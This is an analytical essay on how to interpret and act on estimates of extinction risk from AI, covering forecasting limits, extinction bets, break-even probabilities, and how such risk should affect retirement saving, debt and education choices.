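Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar. Political events are harder to compare, but a forecaster could still compare a Greek exit from the euro with other failed negotiations or other withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI has no useful reference class. They write that past animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of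 it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but physicists can use thousands of small impacts to work out how often large ones hit, and they can also work out how much damage a large one would do. No comparable theory connects AI research and regulation to extinction. Carlsmith's six steps organise a person's judgements but still depend on them.

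A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might still point to a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that you can't tell from a record whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster scores higher, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under another common rule. Those totals assume that the two forecast different events. If both answered the same questions, a rough calculation suggests that the judge would need about 100,000 forecasts from each under the logarithmic rule. That is still far too many to collect, since by mid-2025 FRI could score only 38 questions from its tournament.

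Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the numbers are hunches and probably too high. They suspect that belief in the power of AI draws people into the field. They add that the logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible and is wrong, so unsure forecasters have a reason to lean high. But as they acknowledge in a note, the rule rewards people for reporting the mean of the range they believe in. That isn't a bias for decisions, because an expected-value choice uses the arithmetic mean.

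They are right that nobody has validated any method used to produce these numbers, but their suspicion that the numbers are too high is also an unvalidated judgement.

### Doing without a number

Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus and used to work at FRI, replied that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, only in vaguer words. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write about policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", which could mean one in a hundred to one reader and one in a billion to another.

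Stating risks as numbers also shows how people would respond to news. In Hickman's example, a sceptic puts the risk at one in a million and a worried person puts it at 10%. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate to one in a thousand. The worried person, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%.

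The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, already comes to one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total. This error supports Hickman's argument, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely".

Her evidence that such forecasts work is less convincing. Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion. Some commentators were still sure it wouldn't happen. But Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works for politics, where forecasts can often be checked within months.

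Readers commenting on AI as Normal Technology's essay also objected that policymakers have to decide how much to give up to reduce a risk, and that any such decision reflects some view of how likely the risk is. Suppose that giving up 20 units of value would certainly prevent a loss of 1,000, and someone who cares only about expected value refuses. They are acting as if the chance of the loss is below 2%, whether or not they would give that number. Another reader noted that the uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development partly because they expect restrictions to increase existential risk, which is also a forecast.

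Refusing a precaution doesn't always imply a low probability, though. Someone might think the risk is 5% and still refuse because the precaution would violate other people's rights. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that a government that restricts AI models burdens people who can reasonably reject the forecast behind the policy, and owes them a better justification than a hunch.

### From public policy to private choices

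That argument about legitimacy mostly doesn't apply to private choices, and Narayanan and Kapoor allow that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. People who spend their own savings on a hunch don't have to justify it to the public, though a parent who spends a child's college fund may owe the child a justification.

Their doubts about accuracy apply to personal decisions as much as to government policy, but one danger they describe is smaller for personal decisions. If policymakers count everyone who might ever live, even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs everything else. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. Someone deciding how much to save has only a limited amount to gain or lose, and so can ignore a one-in-a-million risk.

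Private choices also differ in which probability matters. Saving more or less has no effect on whether AI causes a catastrophe, so a saver needs to know the total risk. Someone considering work on AI safety needs to know how much their work would reduce that risk, which p(doom) doesn't measure.

Even an accurate estimate of the overall risk can leave out what a person most needs to know. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. They never asked whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles, so they could not have known what to build even if their forecast had been perfect. Likewise, someone who knows that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving still doesn't know what their skills or savings will be worth if it does.

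Harford sees some promise in forecasting smaller harms, which people can observe and check against the forecasts. In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, AI systems forecast AI-caused disasters killing anywhere from a thousand people to a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of the largest at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. But in FRI's tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with views on existential risk, so a good record on small disasters may be little help in judging who is right about extinction.

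### Betting when nobody can collect

In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a person's degree of belief, or credence, by the bets they would accept. Someone with a 10% credence in a claim should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences follow certain rules of consistency chooses as if they had a probability for every event and a value for every outcome, and picked the option with the highest expected value. On this view, people can have credences without thinking of a number.

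The method doesn't work for extinction. A ticket that pays $1 if everyone dies is worthless even to someone who is certain it will happen. A ticket that pays $1 in 2036 if humanity survives is worth the same as an ordinary bond that pays $1 in 2036, because nobody could spend the bond's dollar after extinction either. These tickets violate the assumption in Savage's theory that a prize is worth the same whichever way the world turns out.

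Bettors can get around this problem by having the optimist pay first (Econlib, 2012). In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). The bet covers extinction but not other existential catastrophes, so Caplan wins if AI takes permanent control but some biological humans still live on the Earth's surface.

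Suppose that Yudkowsky spends the $100 at once, and that he would value a dollar in 2030 as much as a dollar in 2017 if he were alive to spend it. If p is his probability of extinction, he expects to repay (1 − p) × 200, so the bet is fair to him when

100 = (1 − p) × 200

This gives p = 50%. On these assumptions, only someone with a probability above 50% should take Yudkowsky's side, and only someone below 50% should take Caplan's. But many people would rather have money sooner even if they were sure to survive. If a person discounts future money by d a year, the break-even probability over these 13 years is

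p = 1 − (1 + d)^13 / 2

A discount rate of 2% brings it down to 35%, and a rate of 5.5% brings it down to about zero.

Caplan similarly called the deal primarily a bet that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could have doubled his money without Yudkowsky. Another economist, Scott Sumner, asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since nobody will have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world. This is a serious problem for inferring a probability from the bet. If a bank offers a loan at 3% above inflation, borrowers should prefer it whatever they think about AI, because they repay neither loan if the world ends and the bank's is cheaper if it doesn't.

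The lender also has to consider default. As iter.ca points out, someone who expects the world to end will presumably spend the money. If Caplan thought there was a one-in-ten chance that Yudkowsky would fail to pay if the world survived, his break-even probability would be 44% instead of 50%.

Yudkowsky did not present the bet as a considered forecast either. He explained in the comments that he had just lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, while Caplan had never lost a public bet. He was jokingly trying to use Caplan's winning streak to save the world.

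Caplan (2026) announces a second bet in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. He paid Greg Colburn $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date in 2030. The money doubles in less than four years, a real interest rate of more than 18% a year. Discounting matters less over such a short time, and a 2% rate lowers the break-even probability only from 50% to about 46%. Taking this bet is therefore a clearer sign that Colburn is pessimistic, unless the publicity was worth the money to him.

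Caplan adds that he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, as he thinks they would if they took their own view seriously. This argument has some force against people who are nearly certain of extinction, but very little against someone who puts the risk at 10%. A 10% risk over ten years lowers the expected cost of a loan by only about one percentage point a year, because the borrower will probably have to repay it. Someone who borrowed heavily on that basis would have a 90% chance of spending the 2030s in debt.

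For the same reason, we can't learn much about a 10% risk from financial markets. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if investors expected AI either to end the world or to make it vastly richer, they would save less, and real interest rates would rise. They calculate that certain growth of 30% a year instead of 2% would raise real rates from 3% to 31%. The 30-year real rate in the United States was below zero in March 2022 and 1.6% at the end of that year, so investors evidently didn't think either outcome was nearly certain. But even if every investor had believed in a 10% risk over ten years, real rates would have been only about one percentage point higher, which is less than the 30-year rate moved in those nine months. Low rates are therefore hardly any evidence that investors reject a 10% risk.

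### Starting from the decision

Someone who doesn't know their own probability of catastrophe can start by working out the break-even probability, at which the two options they are choosing between are equally good. Then they only need to judge whether the risk is higher or lower than that.

As an illustration, suppose that someone can spend 100 on themselves today, or invest it and receive 150 later if the world survives. Assume that they care equally about money now and later, and that they enjoy the 100 in full if they spend it today. The two options are equally good when

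(1 − p) × 150 = 100

so the break-even probability is 1 − 100/150, or one-third. Investing is the better choice at any lower risk. If the investment returns only 110, the break-even probability is 1 − 100/110, or 9.1%.

People who disagree about the risk from AI can therefore agree about what to do. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 25% should both invest for a return of 150, and disagree only about smaller returns. A commenter on Hanania's article argues similarly that policy should be much the same whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 17%.

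The method also makes it less important whether a probability counts as high. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their number were about a thousand times lower. Either way, a 15% risk is low enough to justify investing 100 for a return of 150, but too high to justify investing 100 for a return of 110.

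### Ranges and worst cases

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside an AI lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Someone that uncertain might prefer an imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities such as 0.1% to 30%. The table gives the expected return from investing 100 at three probabilities in that range.

| Return if the world survives | Break-even probability | Expected return at 0.1% risk | At 10% | At 30% |
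|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 33.3% | 149.9 | 135 | 105 |
| 110 | 9.1% | 109.9 | 99 | 77 |

With a return of 150, investing beats spending the 100 at every probability in the range, so the person can decide without narrowing the range. If the return is 110, investing is better at only some of those probabilities, so the person needs a further rule to decide.

An expected-value maximiser picks a single probability and acts on it. At 10%, the investment that pays 110 has an expected return of 99, so they turn it down, but at 9% the expected return is 100.1, so they accept it. The choice depends on a percentage point that nobody can defend, but a mistake this close to the break-even probability costs very little. Someone who uses 10% when they should have used 9% loses 0.1. Larger errors cost more: someone who turns down the investment when they should have used 0.1% loses about 10, and someone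 who accepts it when they should have used 30% loses 23.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a more cautious rule in 1989. The person finds each option's lowest expected value across their range of probabilities, then chooses the option for which that value is highest. Spending the 100 is worth 100 at any probability, so they take the investment that pays 150, which is worth at least 105, and reject the one that pays 110, which might be worth only 77. The rule uses the worst probability in the range. Someone who looked only at the worst outcome, in which everyone dies and the investment is worth nothing, would never save.

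Under this rule, a person acts as if the risk is 30% when they invest, but as if it is 0.1% when they are offered a loan that they must repay only if the world survives, because a borrower's worst case is having to repay. The rule also depends heavily on where the range ends. If the top were 35%, the investment that pays 150 would be worth only 97.5 in the worst case, and they would turn that down too. Anyone who chose a range because they couldn't defend an exact number may find an exact endpoint just as hard to defend.

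In a 2010 paper, the philosopher Adam Elga argues against all imprecise credences because they can lead people to turn down a guaranteed profit. His example uses two bets on the same event, but a pair of loans works the same way. Suppose a person with the range of 0.1% to 30% can invest 100 now to receive 110 if the world survives. Soon afterwards, someone offers to give them 101 immediately if they agree to repay 109 if the world survives. The worst-case rule rejects each offer when the person considers it alone. Accepting both would have guaranteed them a profit of 1 immediately, plus another 1 if the world survived.

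Someone with a single probability can't make this mistake. They take the investment if their probability is below 9.1% and the loan if it is above 7.3%, so they always accept at least one of the offers.

A defender of the worst-case rule can reply that a person who knows both offers are coming should judge them as a package, and would then accept both under the rule. The rule fails only when the second offer comes as a surprise. Missing an occasional unforeseen profit may be reasonable if the alternative is pretending to know more than one does. Elga's argument shows that using a range has drawbacks, but it doesn't help anyone find the right single number.

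### How far to defer

Most people would rather borrow an expert's probability than invent one. The difficulty, as Hanania says, is that the experts disagree.

The philosopher David Christensen gives an example of how disagreement should affect our confidence. Two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. If they are equally good at arithmetic, each should become much less confident in their own answer. The friends know each other's records and can check with a calculator, but outsiders to the AI debate can't check the experts' estimates this way, and they can't easily tell which experts are equally likely to be right.

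In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz says that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", so we can learn little about the world from them. Yet she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than more worried experts. Disagreement on this scale is a reason to doubt every confident estimate, including one that puts the risk close to zero.

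The break-even method makes deference easier, because a person doesn't have to settle exactly how much to trust each side. Suppose that two advisers give 1% and 25% for the period that matters to an investment. If the return is 150, the person should invest whichever adviser they trust. If the return is 110, they should invest unless they give the worried adviser more than about a third of the weight, since

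(2/3) × 1% + (1/3) × 25% = 9%

Ten people who formed their views by reading one another provide much less evidence than ten who worked separately, so the number of experts is a poor guide to how much weight their estimates deserve. A reader can also defer to AI researchers about the technology without deferring to them about how governments will react. Someone who has studied the arguments can reasonably move some way from the experts' average. But someone who settles on 0.01% or 90% after a weekend of reading should be able to explain what so many better-informed people have missed.

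### When the estimate may change

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains that he had always been more anxious about climate change than about AI, but he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed and that he had thought much less about AI. In 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, who announced just after winning a Fields Medal that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, invited him to advise a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers accepted because he didn't know how worried he ought to be and decided it was time to think about the question.

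A year of news about AI could easily change an estimate of extinction risk, unlike the 10% chance of drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten, which no amount of research will change. Joining an advisory panel is therefore a sensible step for someone so unsure, because it requires little of them, they would learn something, and they can resign.

Suppose someone puts the risk at 10% today and expects to revise it within a year to either 1% or 19%, with equal probability. (These must average 10%, or the person should already have changed their estimate.) They can invest 100 now for a return of 110, or wait a year and then decide on the same terms. Investing now has an expected return of 99, which is 1 less than if they spent the money. If they wait and their estimate falls to 1%, they can invest for an expected return of 108.9, a gain of 8.9. If it rises to 19%, they spend the 100 and lose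 nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 4.45 on average, ignoring the small risk during the year. An investment they could make today and cancel for a full refund would be worth just as much. Neither option would have extra value if their estimate were certain to stay at 10%.

Waiting has this value only if useful evidence arrives. In FRI's eight-week study, even the best cruxes had only a small effect, which suggests that someone with a settled view may learn little by 2030. An estimate can also change without new evidence, as Carlsmith's did with his mood. Waiting for a mood to pass adds no information, but it keeps people from making a permanent decision when they are unusually frightened or complacent.

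Delay can also cause losses, because some opportunities expire and some benefits go only to people who act early. For example, an employee who postpones joining a pension scheme until the risk from AI is clearer usually loses the employer's contributions for every year they wait.

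## Saving for retirement and finishing a degree

In November 2026, Business Insider asked six AI safety experts how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, and whether the danger has changed how they save for retirement. The Indian newspaper Mint and the Greek article *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη* (Ημέρα, 2026) relay their answers.

| Expert | Estimate | Period | Retirement saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99.9% for extinction, unless humanity changes course | 100 years | Pays in as much as he can |
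| Zvi Mowshowitz, Balsa Research | About 70% for catastrophe or extinction | His lifetime, mostly the next 2 to 20 years | Plans much as he would anyway |
| Nate Soares, Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Above 50% for extinction | 10 years | Has stopped |
| David Krueger, Evitable | Above 50% for extinction | Possibly within 5 years | Spends no time on it |
| Adam Gleave, FAR.AI | 15% for catastrophe or extinction | Several decades | Saves more than before |
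| Andreas Kirsch, formerly Google DeepMind | Thinks extinction possible, gives no figure | – | Has changed nothing |

These three experts' retirement saving doesn't match their estimates of existential risk from AI. Yampolskiy has the highest estimate and puts in as much as he can, while Soares and Krueger have lower estimates and save nothing or ignore the question.

The different time periods explain part of this. If the risk is spread evenly, 99.9% over a century works out to 6.7% a year, and so does 50% over ten years. At that rate, humanity would have about a 25% chance of lasting another twenty years. Yampolskiy and Soares may therefore see almost the same yearly danger, but they have made opposite choices.

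Yampolskiy saves for retirement because even a 0.1% chance of survival leaves a future in which he would rather not be poor. That explains why he saves at all, but not why he saves so much, since he could spend the money now. According to Ημέρα, he is comfortable enough to make the largest contributions he can, and he avoids luxuries anyway, so he may not be giving up much.

Soares's decision not to save for retirement is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, Gioino (2026) quotes him from an October podcast: "I do not save for retirement right now." A 401(k) is an American employer-sponsored retirement account. Soares left Google in 2014, and people generally can't pay into a former employer's plan, so his old account would have received nothing new whatever he thought about AI. In *What does it do to your daily life*,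 on their book's website (If Anyone Builds It), he and Eliezer Yudkowsky also explain that they could retire tomorrow and be fine even if the world lasted into their old age. They say their lack of 401(k) contributions "isn't very informative", and they are right, because people who already have enough for retirement don't need to save more, whatever their p(doom).

Krueger turned down lucrative jobs at technology companies to work on AI risk, and has also decided against having children. Gleave saves more because he fears AI will take away his income long before it threatens his life. None of these people is a model for someone with an ordinary salary and a 10% estimate, who needs to know how much that estimate alone should change their plans.

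### How far a 10% risk lowers saving

Economists often model the satisfaction people get from spending as a logarithm. Under this model, called log utility, each doubling of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction, so an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much.

Let x be the share of income that a worker saves, and s the chance that humanity survives until they retire. Let b be the weight of retirement compared with the working years, and let R be the amount that each saved dollar grows to. The worker chooses x to make this total as large as possible:

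ln(1 − x) + bs × ln(Rx)

Saving slightly more reduces the first term at the rate 1/(1 − x) and increases the second at the rate bs/x. At the best choice the two rates are equal, which gives

x = bs / (1 + bs)

The fraction the worker should save doesn't depend on the return R. A higher return makes each saved dollar more useful, but it also means the worker needs to save fewer dollars, and with log utility these effects cancel exactly. A worker who expects AI to raise stock prices sharply should therefore save the same fraction as an otherwise identical worker who doesn't.

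The table uses b = 0.25, an illustrative value at which someone with no fear of extinction saves 20%.

| Risk of extinction before retirement | s | Share saved | Per year on $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20% | $12,000 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 18.4% | $11,020 |
| 10% in each of three decades | 0.729 | 15.4% | $9,250 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 11.1% | $6,670 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 7.0% | $4,190 |

A 10% risk lowers saving by $980 a year, or about $80 a month. The larger cut to 15.4% applies to someone thirty years from retirement who expects the danger to continue at the same rate after the first decade. If they think the next ten years will settle whether people can control AI, 18.4% is the better figure. They would have to put the risk of extinction before they retire at 56% to justify halving their saving from 20% to 10%.

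The formula can also be used to test Yampolskiy's argument. If he had a 0.1% chance of reaching retirement, he should save 0.025% of his income, which is $15 a year on $60,000. If the risk is the same every year, his estimate implies a 25% chance of surviving the next twenty years, and he should save 5.9%. Both figures are above zero but far below the most he can contribute.

Some people fear a poor old age more than log utility assumes. Suppose an extra dollar is worth only an eighth as much when spending doubles, and the worker would still save 20% without the AI risk. They would then save 19.4% at a 10% risk, 16.6% at 50% and 14.3% at 70%. A strong fear of poverty can therefore justify most or all of Mowshowitz's decision to plan for retirement much as he would otherwise. At a 10% risk, the choice between this assumption and log utility hardly matters, because the cut in saving is small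 under either.

### If people survive but the economy doesn't stay the same

Savings would be worthless if humanity went extinct, but they might also be worthless if AI made everyone extremely wealthy. Mint reports that in January 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told people not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement" over the next 10 or 20 years. He expects AI and robots to produce so much that savings become "irrelevant", and he predicts a "universal high income". Gleave worries instead that people will need their savings sooner because nobody will pay for their work.

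The saving formula can include all of these futures. W is the sum of each future's probability multiplied by the weight that spending from savings would have in it, and the share to save is W/(1 + W). Extinction has a weight of zero. So does abundance, because an extra dollar adds almost nothing for someone already rich. An ordinary retirement keeps its weight of 0.25. If wages collapse when the worker is 45, savings might have to last forty years instead of twenty, so that future has a weight of 0.5.

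| Extinction | Abundance | Wages collapse | Ordinary retirement | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 18.4% |
| 10% | 30% | 0% | 60% | 13.0% |
| 10% | 0% | 30% | 60% | 23.1% |
| 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 18.4% |

The probabilities are invented, but they show that the other futures can easily affect saving more than extinction does. A 30% chance of abundance lowers saving more than three times as much as the 10% chance of extinction. With a 30% chance of a wage collapse, the worker saves more than someone who never thinks about AI, despite the 10% chance of extinction. In the last row, the effects of abundance and collapse cancel out.

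In this example, each percentage point of probability for a wage collapse offsets one point for extinction or abundance. Gleave puts catastrophe or extinction at 15%. If he treated all of that as extinction and ignored abundance, he should save more than usual if he thought a wage collapse was more than 15% likely. Soares doesn't have this reason to save. Mint's *‘I don't save for retirement now’* reports his joke that there will be full employment until the moment AI kills everyone.

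It is hard to know which future to expect, partly because abundance and a wage collapse could happen together. *FP! Week In Review #41*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes AI 2040, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, the economy grows by 50% in 2032 and by an average of 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12%. The article dismisses these economic assumptions as absurd. But even a much milder version would leave many people without wages in a very rich country, and their share of the wealth would depend on what they owned and what the government paid them.

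According to Dagens PS, Olivia Mitchell, of the Wharton School's pension research centre, objects to Musk's forecast because greater wealth from AI is no guarantee that everyone will get some of it. Someone who stops saving because of the forecast is relying on a political decision that nobody has made yet, and if it goes against them, they will need the savings they didn't build up. Someone who keeps saving and turns out not to need the money will have lost some spending in their working years but will be rich anyway. Stopping too soon is the worse mistake, which is a good reason not to give abundance much weight without strong evidence for it.

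Gleave has also changed what he invests in. About half of his portfolio is in broad global share indexes. Much of the rest is in companies that supply the AI industry, including CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power, and the memory-chip makers Micron and SK Hynix. He reasons that if AI turns out not to be very important, he will lose money on these shares but have many years of wages to make up the loss. If AI takes over his kind of work, the shares may rise as his wages disappear.

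That is a sensible hedge for someone in mid-career, but less so for a 63-year-old, who has few years of wages left to make up a loss. It could also fail when he needs it, because AI could replace his job while competition drives down the profits of the companies he chose. Keeping half in global indexes reduces that risk. Yampolskiy refuses to invest directly in companies that develop advanced AI.

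### Employer contributions, early withdrawals and debt

Many American employers add money when a worker pays into a 401(k). If an employer adds 50 cents per dollar, $100 of pay becomes $150 before any return, so the break-even probability of extinction before retirement is again one-third. If the employer adds a full dollar, the break-even probability is 50%. Employers usually match only the first few percent of pay, and some take back the match from people who leave within a few years. A worker who wants to save less because of AI would therefore do best to cut unmatched contributions first.

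People can also withdraw money from a retirement account more easily than many assume. Americans who withdraw from a 401(k) before age 59½ generally pay income tax and a 10% penalty. A worker with a 20% tax rate who takes $100 as pay has $80 to spend. If they put the $100 into the account without a match and soon withdraw it, they have $70, or $10 less. With a 50% match that they are entitled to keep, they have $105, more than if they had never saved it. Many plans restrict withdrawals while someone still works for the employer, but people who leave can usually take their money out.

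Being able to withdraw savings early helps a saver who expects to revise their estimate of AI risk. If they became convinced in 2029 that a catastrophe was near, they could withdraw the money and spend it, though a catastrophe might come too suddenly for that. Savers in other countries may have less freedom. People in Britain usually can't take money from a private pension before the age of 55, rising to 57 in 2028, so for a 30-year-old there the decision to save is much harder to undo.

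Paying off debt is also a form of saving, and a 10% risk of extinction over ten years barely changes the case for it. At that risk, a credit card that charges 22% a year still has an expected cost of about 21% a year, and few investments can be expected to earn that much.

Soares and Yudkowsky write on the If Anyone Builds It website that people often ask why they don't take out giant thirty-year loans that they expect never to have to repay. They answer that no bank would lend to someone who planned to spend the money and be dead before it was due, and that they won't lie to get a loan. Mowshowitz adds that a loan gives people less extra to spend than it seems to, because someone who intends to repay a debt due in 2033 has to start preparing well before then. He makes an exception for mortgages, which let people borrow for a long time at a low rate.

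### A degree that pays off over forty years

Education resembles saving because students give up money now to earn more later, but a degree can't be cashed out. For example, a degree might cost a student $60,000 more than going straight to work and add $10,000 a year to their pay for forty years. Ignoring AI risk and without discounting later earnings, the extra pay totals $400,000.

With a 10% risk of extinction over the first decade, the graduate can expect to collect about 9.5 of the first ten years' extra pay, because extinction could happen partway through the decade. They then have a 90% chance of collecting the next thirty years' extra pay, which averages 27 years' worth. The expected total is 36.5 years' worth, or about $365,000.

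| What happens | Extra pay | Extra pay minus the cost |
|---|---|---|
| No AI risk | $400,000 | $340,000 |
| 10% extinction risk in the first decade | $365,000 | $305,000 |
| 10% in each of the four decades | $326,000 | $266,000 |
| 50% in the first decade | $222,000 | $162,000 |
| No extinction, but the extra pay stops after ten years | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| No extinction, but the extra pay stops after five years | $50,000 | −$10,000 |

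The degree would lose money on average only if the student put the risk of extinction in the first decade above 90%. Ordinary impatience lowers the value of the extra pay more than a 10% risk does. If the student discounts later earnings by 3% a year, the extra pay is worth about $231,000 today without the AI risk and about $212,000 with it.

The last two rows show the greater danger, which is that AI could shrink or remove the extra pay that graduates earn, even if it kills no one. In this example, that wage premium has to last six years to cover the cost of the degree. A student who thinks the premium is equally likely to last the full forty years or vanish after five should expect $225,000 of extra pay. That is $175,000 less than if the premium were certain to last, a drop five times the loss from a 10% extinction risk.

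Whether the wage premium for a degree lasts depends on which work AI takes over first. If AI learns to do office jobs while employers still need people for plumbing and construction, graduates could earn less than tradespeople. If AI takes over nearly everything, the premium disappears along with most wages, and the student would have been better off with $60,000 in the bank. If AI mainly makes skilled people more productive, the premium could grow.

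Arvind Narayanan discussed this choice in a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on* (2026). He allows that people who think AI will be able to replace everything they do within a few years may be right to build wealth as fast as possible, as many in Silicon Valley are trying to do. He himself expects AI to amplify what people can do, so he thinks this is the best time to build skills, especially ones that complement AI. His advice favours a degree that teaches such skills, but gives little support to one whose main value is access to routine office work.

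Some students have already left university. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) describes Joshua Clymer, who took a gap year in autumn 2022, during the second year of his mathematics and computer science degree at Columbia University. He thought there was a high chance that AI would replace most jobs within twenty years. By the time of the article, he was with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. He is only one student, and he had something else he wanted to do, so his choice doesn't show that a student without such an opportunity should leave.

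A gap year costs about one year of the wage premium, or $10,000 in this example, minus whatever the student earns that year, as long as the university keeps their place. Dropping out could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The case for staying is stronger near the end of a degree. If employers pay the premium only to people who finish, a student who has already spent $45,000 of the $60,000 needs it to last only a year and a half to justify spending the rest.

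### Nuclear war and Huntington's disease

These calculations are about what people should do. Economists have studied how people actually react to the possibility of an early death from two other threats, nuclear war and an inherited disease.

In the 1980s, the American economist Joel Slemrod asked whether fear of nuclear war made people save less. He hypothesized that people who expect a shorter future are less willing to put off spending. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), he added several measures of the perceived threat to a standard statistical model of American saving. An earlier version of the research, *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), reports a large and statistically significant effect in every test but does not treat the tests as conclusive. It also suggests that the fear might have reduced investment in education.

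In *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, Slemrod (1990) compared nineteen rich countries between 1981 and 1984, because the effect of fear of war is hard to separate from other changes over time within one country. Where 10% more of the population thought a world war was likely, the private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower, after allowing for other known influences on saving.

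That effect is too large to take at face value. Suppose everyone in a country saves 20% of their income, and a tenth of them become so afraid of war that they stop saving. The national saving rate would fall by only two points, to 18%. For it to fall by 4.1 points, the frightened tenth would have to spend their existing wealth rapidly, or everyone else would have to save less too. More likely, the countries with more fear also differed in other ways, and nineteen countries are too few to rule that out.

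Surveys of individuals give better evidence. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, by Russett and Slemrod, used telephone interviews from April and October 1990. People who said they were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and more likely to be spending more than they earned. The link remained after allowing for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. Gloomy people may still save less for reasons the interviews missed, but the direction of the result matches the saving model's prediction.

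People who saved less because they feared nuclear war reached old age with less money, since the war never came. Their choice may still have been reasonable, just as fire insurance can be worth buying for a house that never burns down.

Huntington's disease provides a cleaner comparison. It is a fatal brain disease that usually begins in middle age, and each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation that causes it. A genetic test can show whether they carry it. In *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (2013), Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey compared people who started with the same risk and then learned whether they carried the mutation. Those who learned they carried it completed less education and job training. They also had less reason to protect their long-term health, and were more likely to smoke and less likely to get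 screened for cancer.

The same researchers found that people who didn't know whether they had the disease behaved differently. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013) reports that few people at risk take the test. Those who don't take it are optimistic about their health and make decisions such as when to retire as if they didn't have the disease, although many of them have it. A probability as high as 50% may hardly affect people's plans, even though a definite diagnosis changes them.

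In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, the psychologist Susan Fiske (1986) describes a friend with cancer who understood that she had a one-third chance of dying but mostly imagined it in the abstract. People who estimate a 10% risk from AI and carry on as before may be imagining that risk in the same way. Their behaviour is not good evidence that they don't believe the number, and at 10% carrying on as before is nearly correct anyway.

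Neither threat matches AI risk exactly. Huntington's disease disables people for years before it kills them, which makes a long education less useful but gives them a reason to save for care. Their families also survive them, so a parent with a fatal illness may save more for their children, whereas nobody inherits after human extinction. AI risk therefore reduces the value of saving for heirs more than a personal risk of the same size does.

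### Mowshowitz's case for an ordinary life

Mowshowitz has long advised people who are frightened of AI to keep living normally, even if they think disaster is likely. His economic argument is close to the one behind log utility. People have few good ways to trade much of their ordinary future for a much better present. The first extra holiday might be wonderful, but the tenth adds much less. Even the most alarming forecasts usually leave enough time for people to face the financial consequences.

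He also thinks that spending as if there were no tomorrow might be fun for a few months, perhaps a year, before it began to feel empty and people started to dread the future they had stopped preparing for. An ordinary plan gives people peace of mind now, whether or not they reach retirement. In Ημέρα, he mentions the security such a plan gives his family as well as himself.

Mowshowitz prefers to think of building up assets instead of saving for retirement, because money could be very useful even in a strange future without retirement. Savings could also let a person take a lower-paid job, move quickly or get through a year without work. Someone who is broke and exhausted can do little to help themselves or anyone else.

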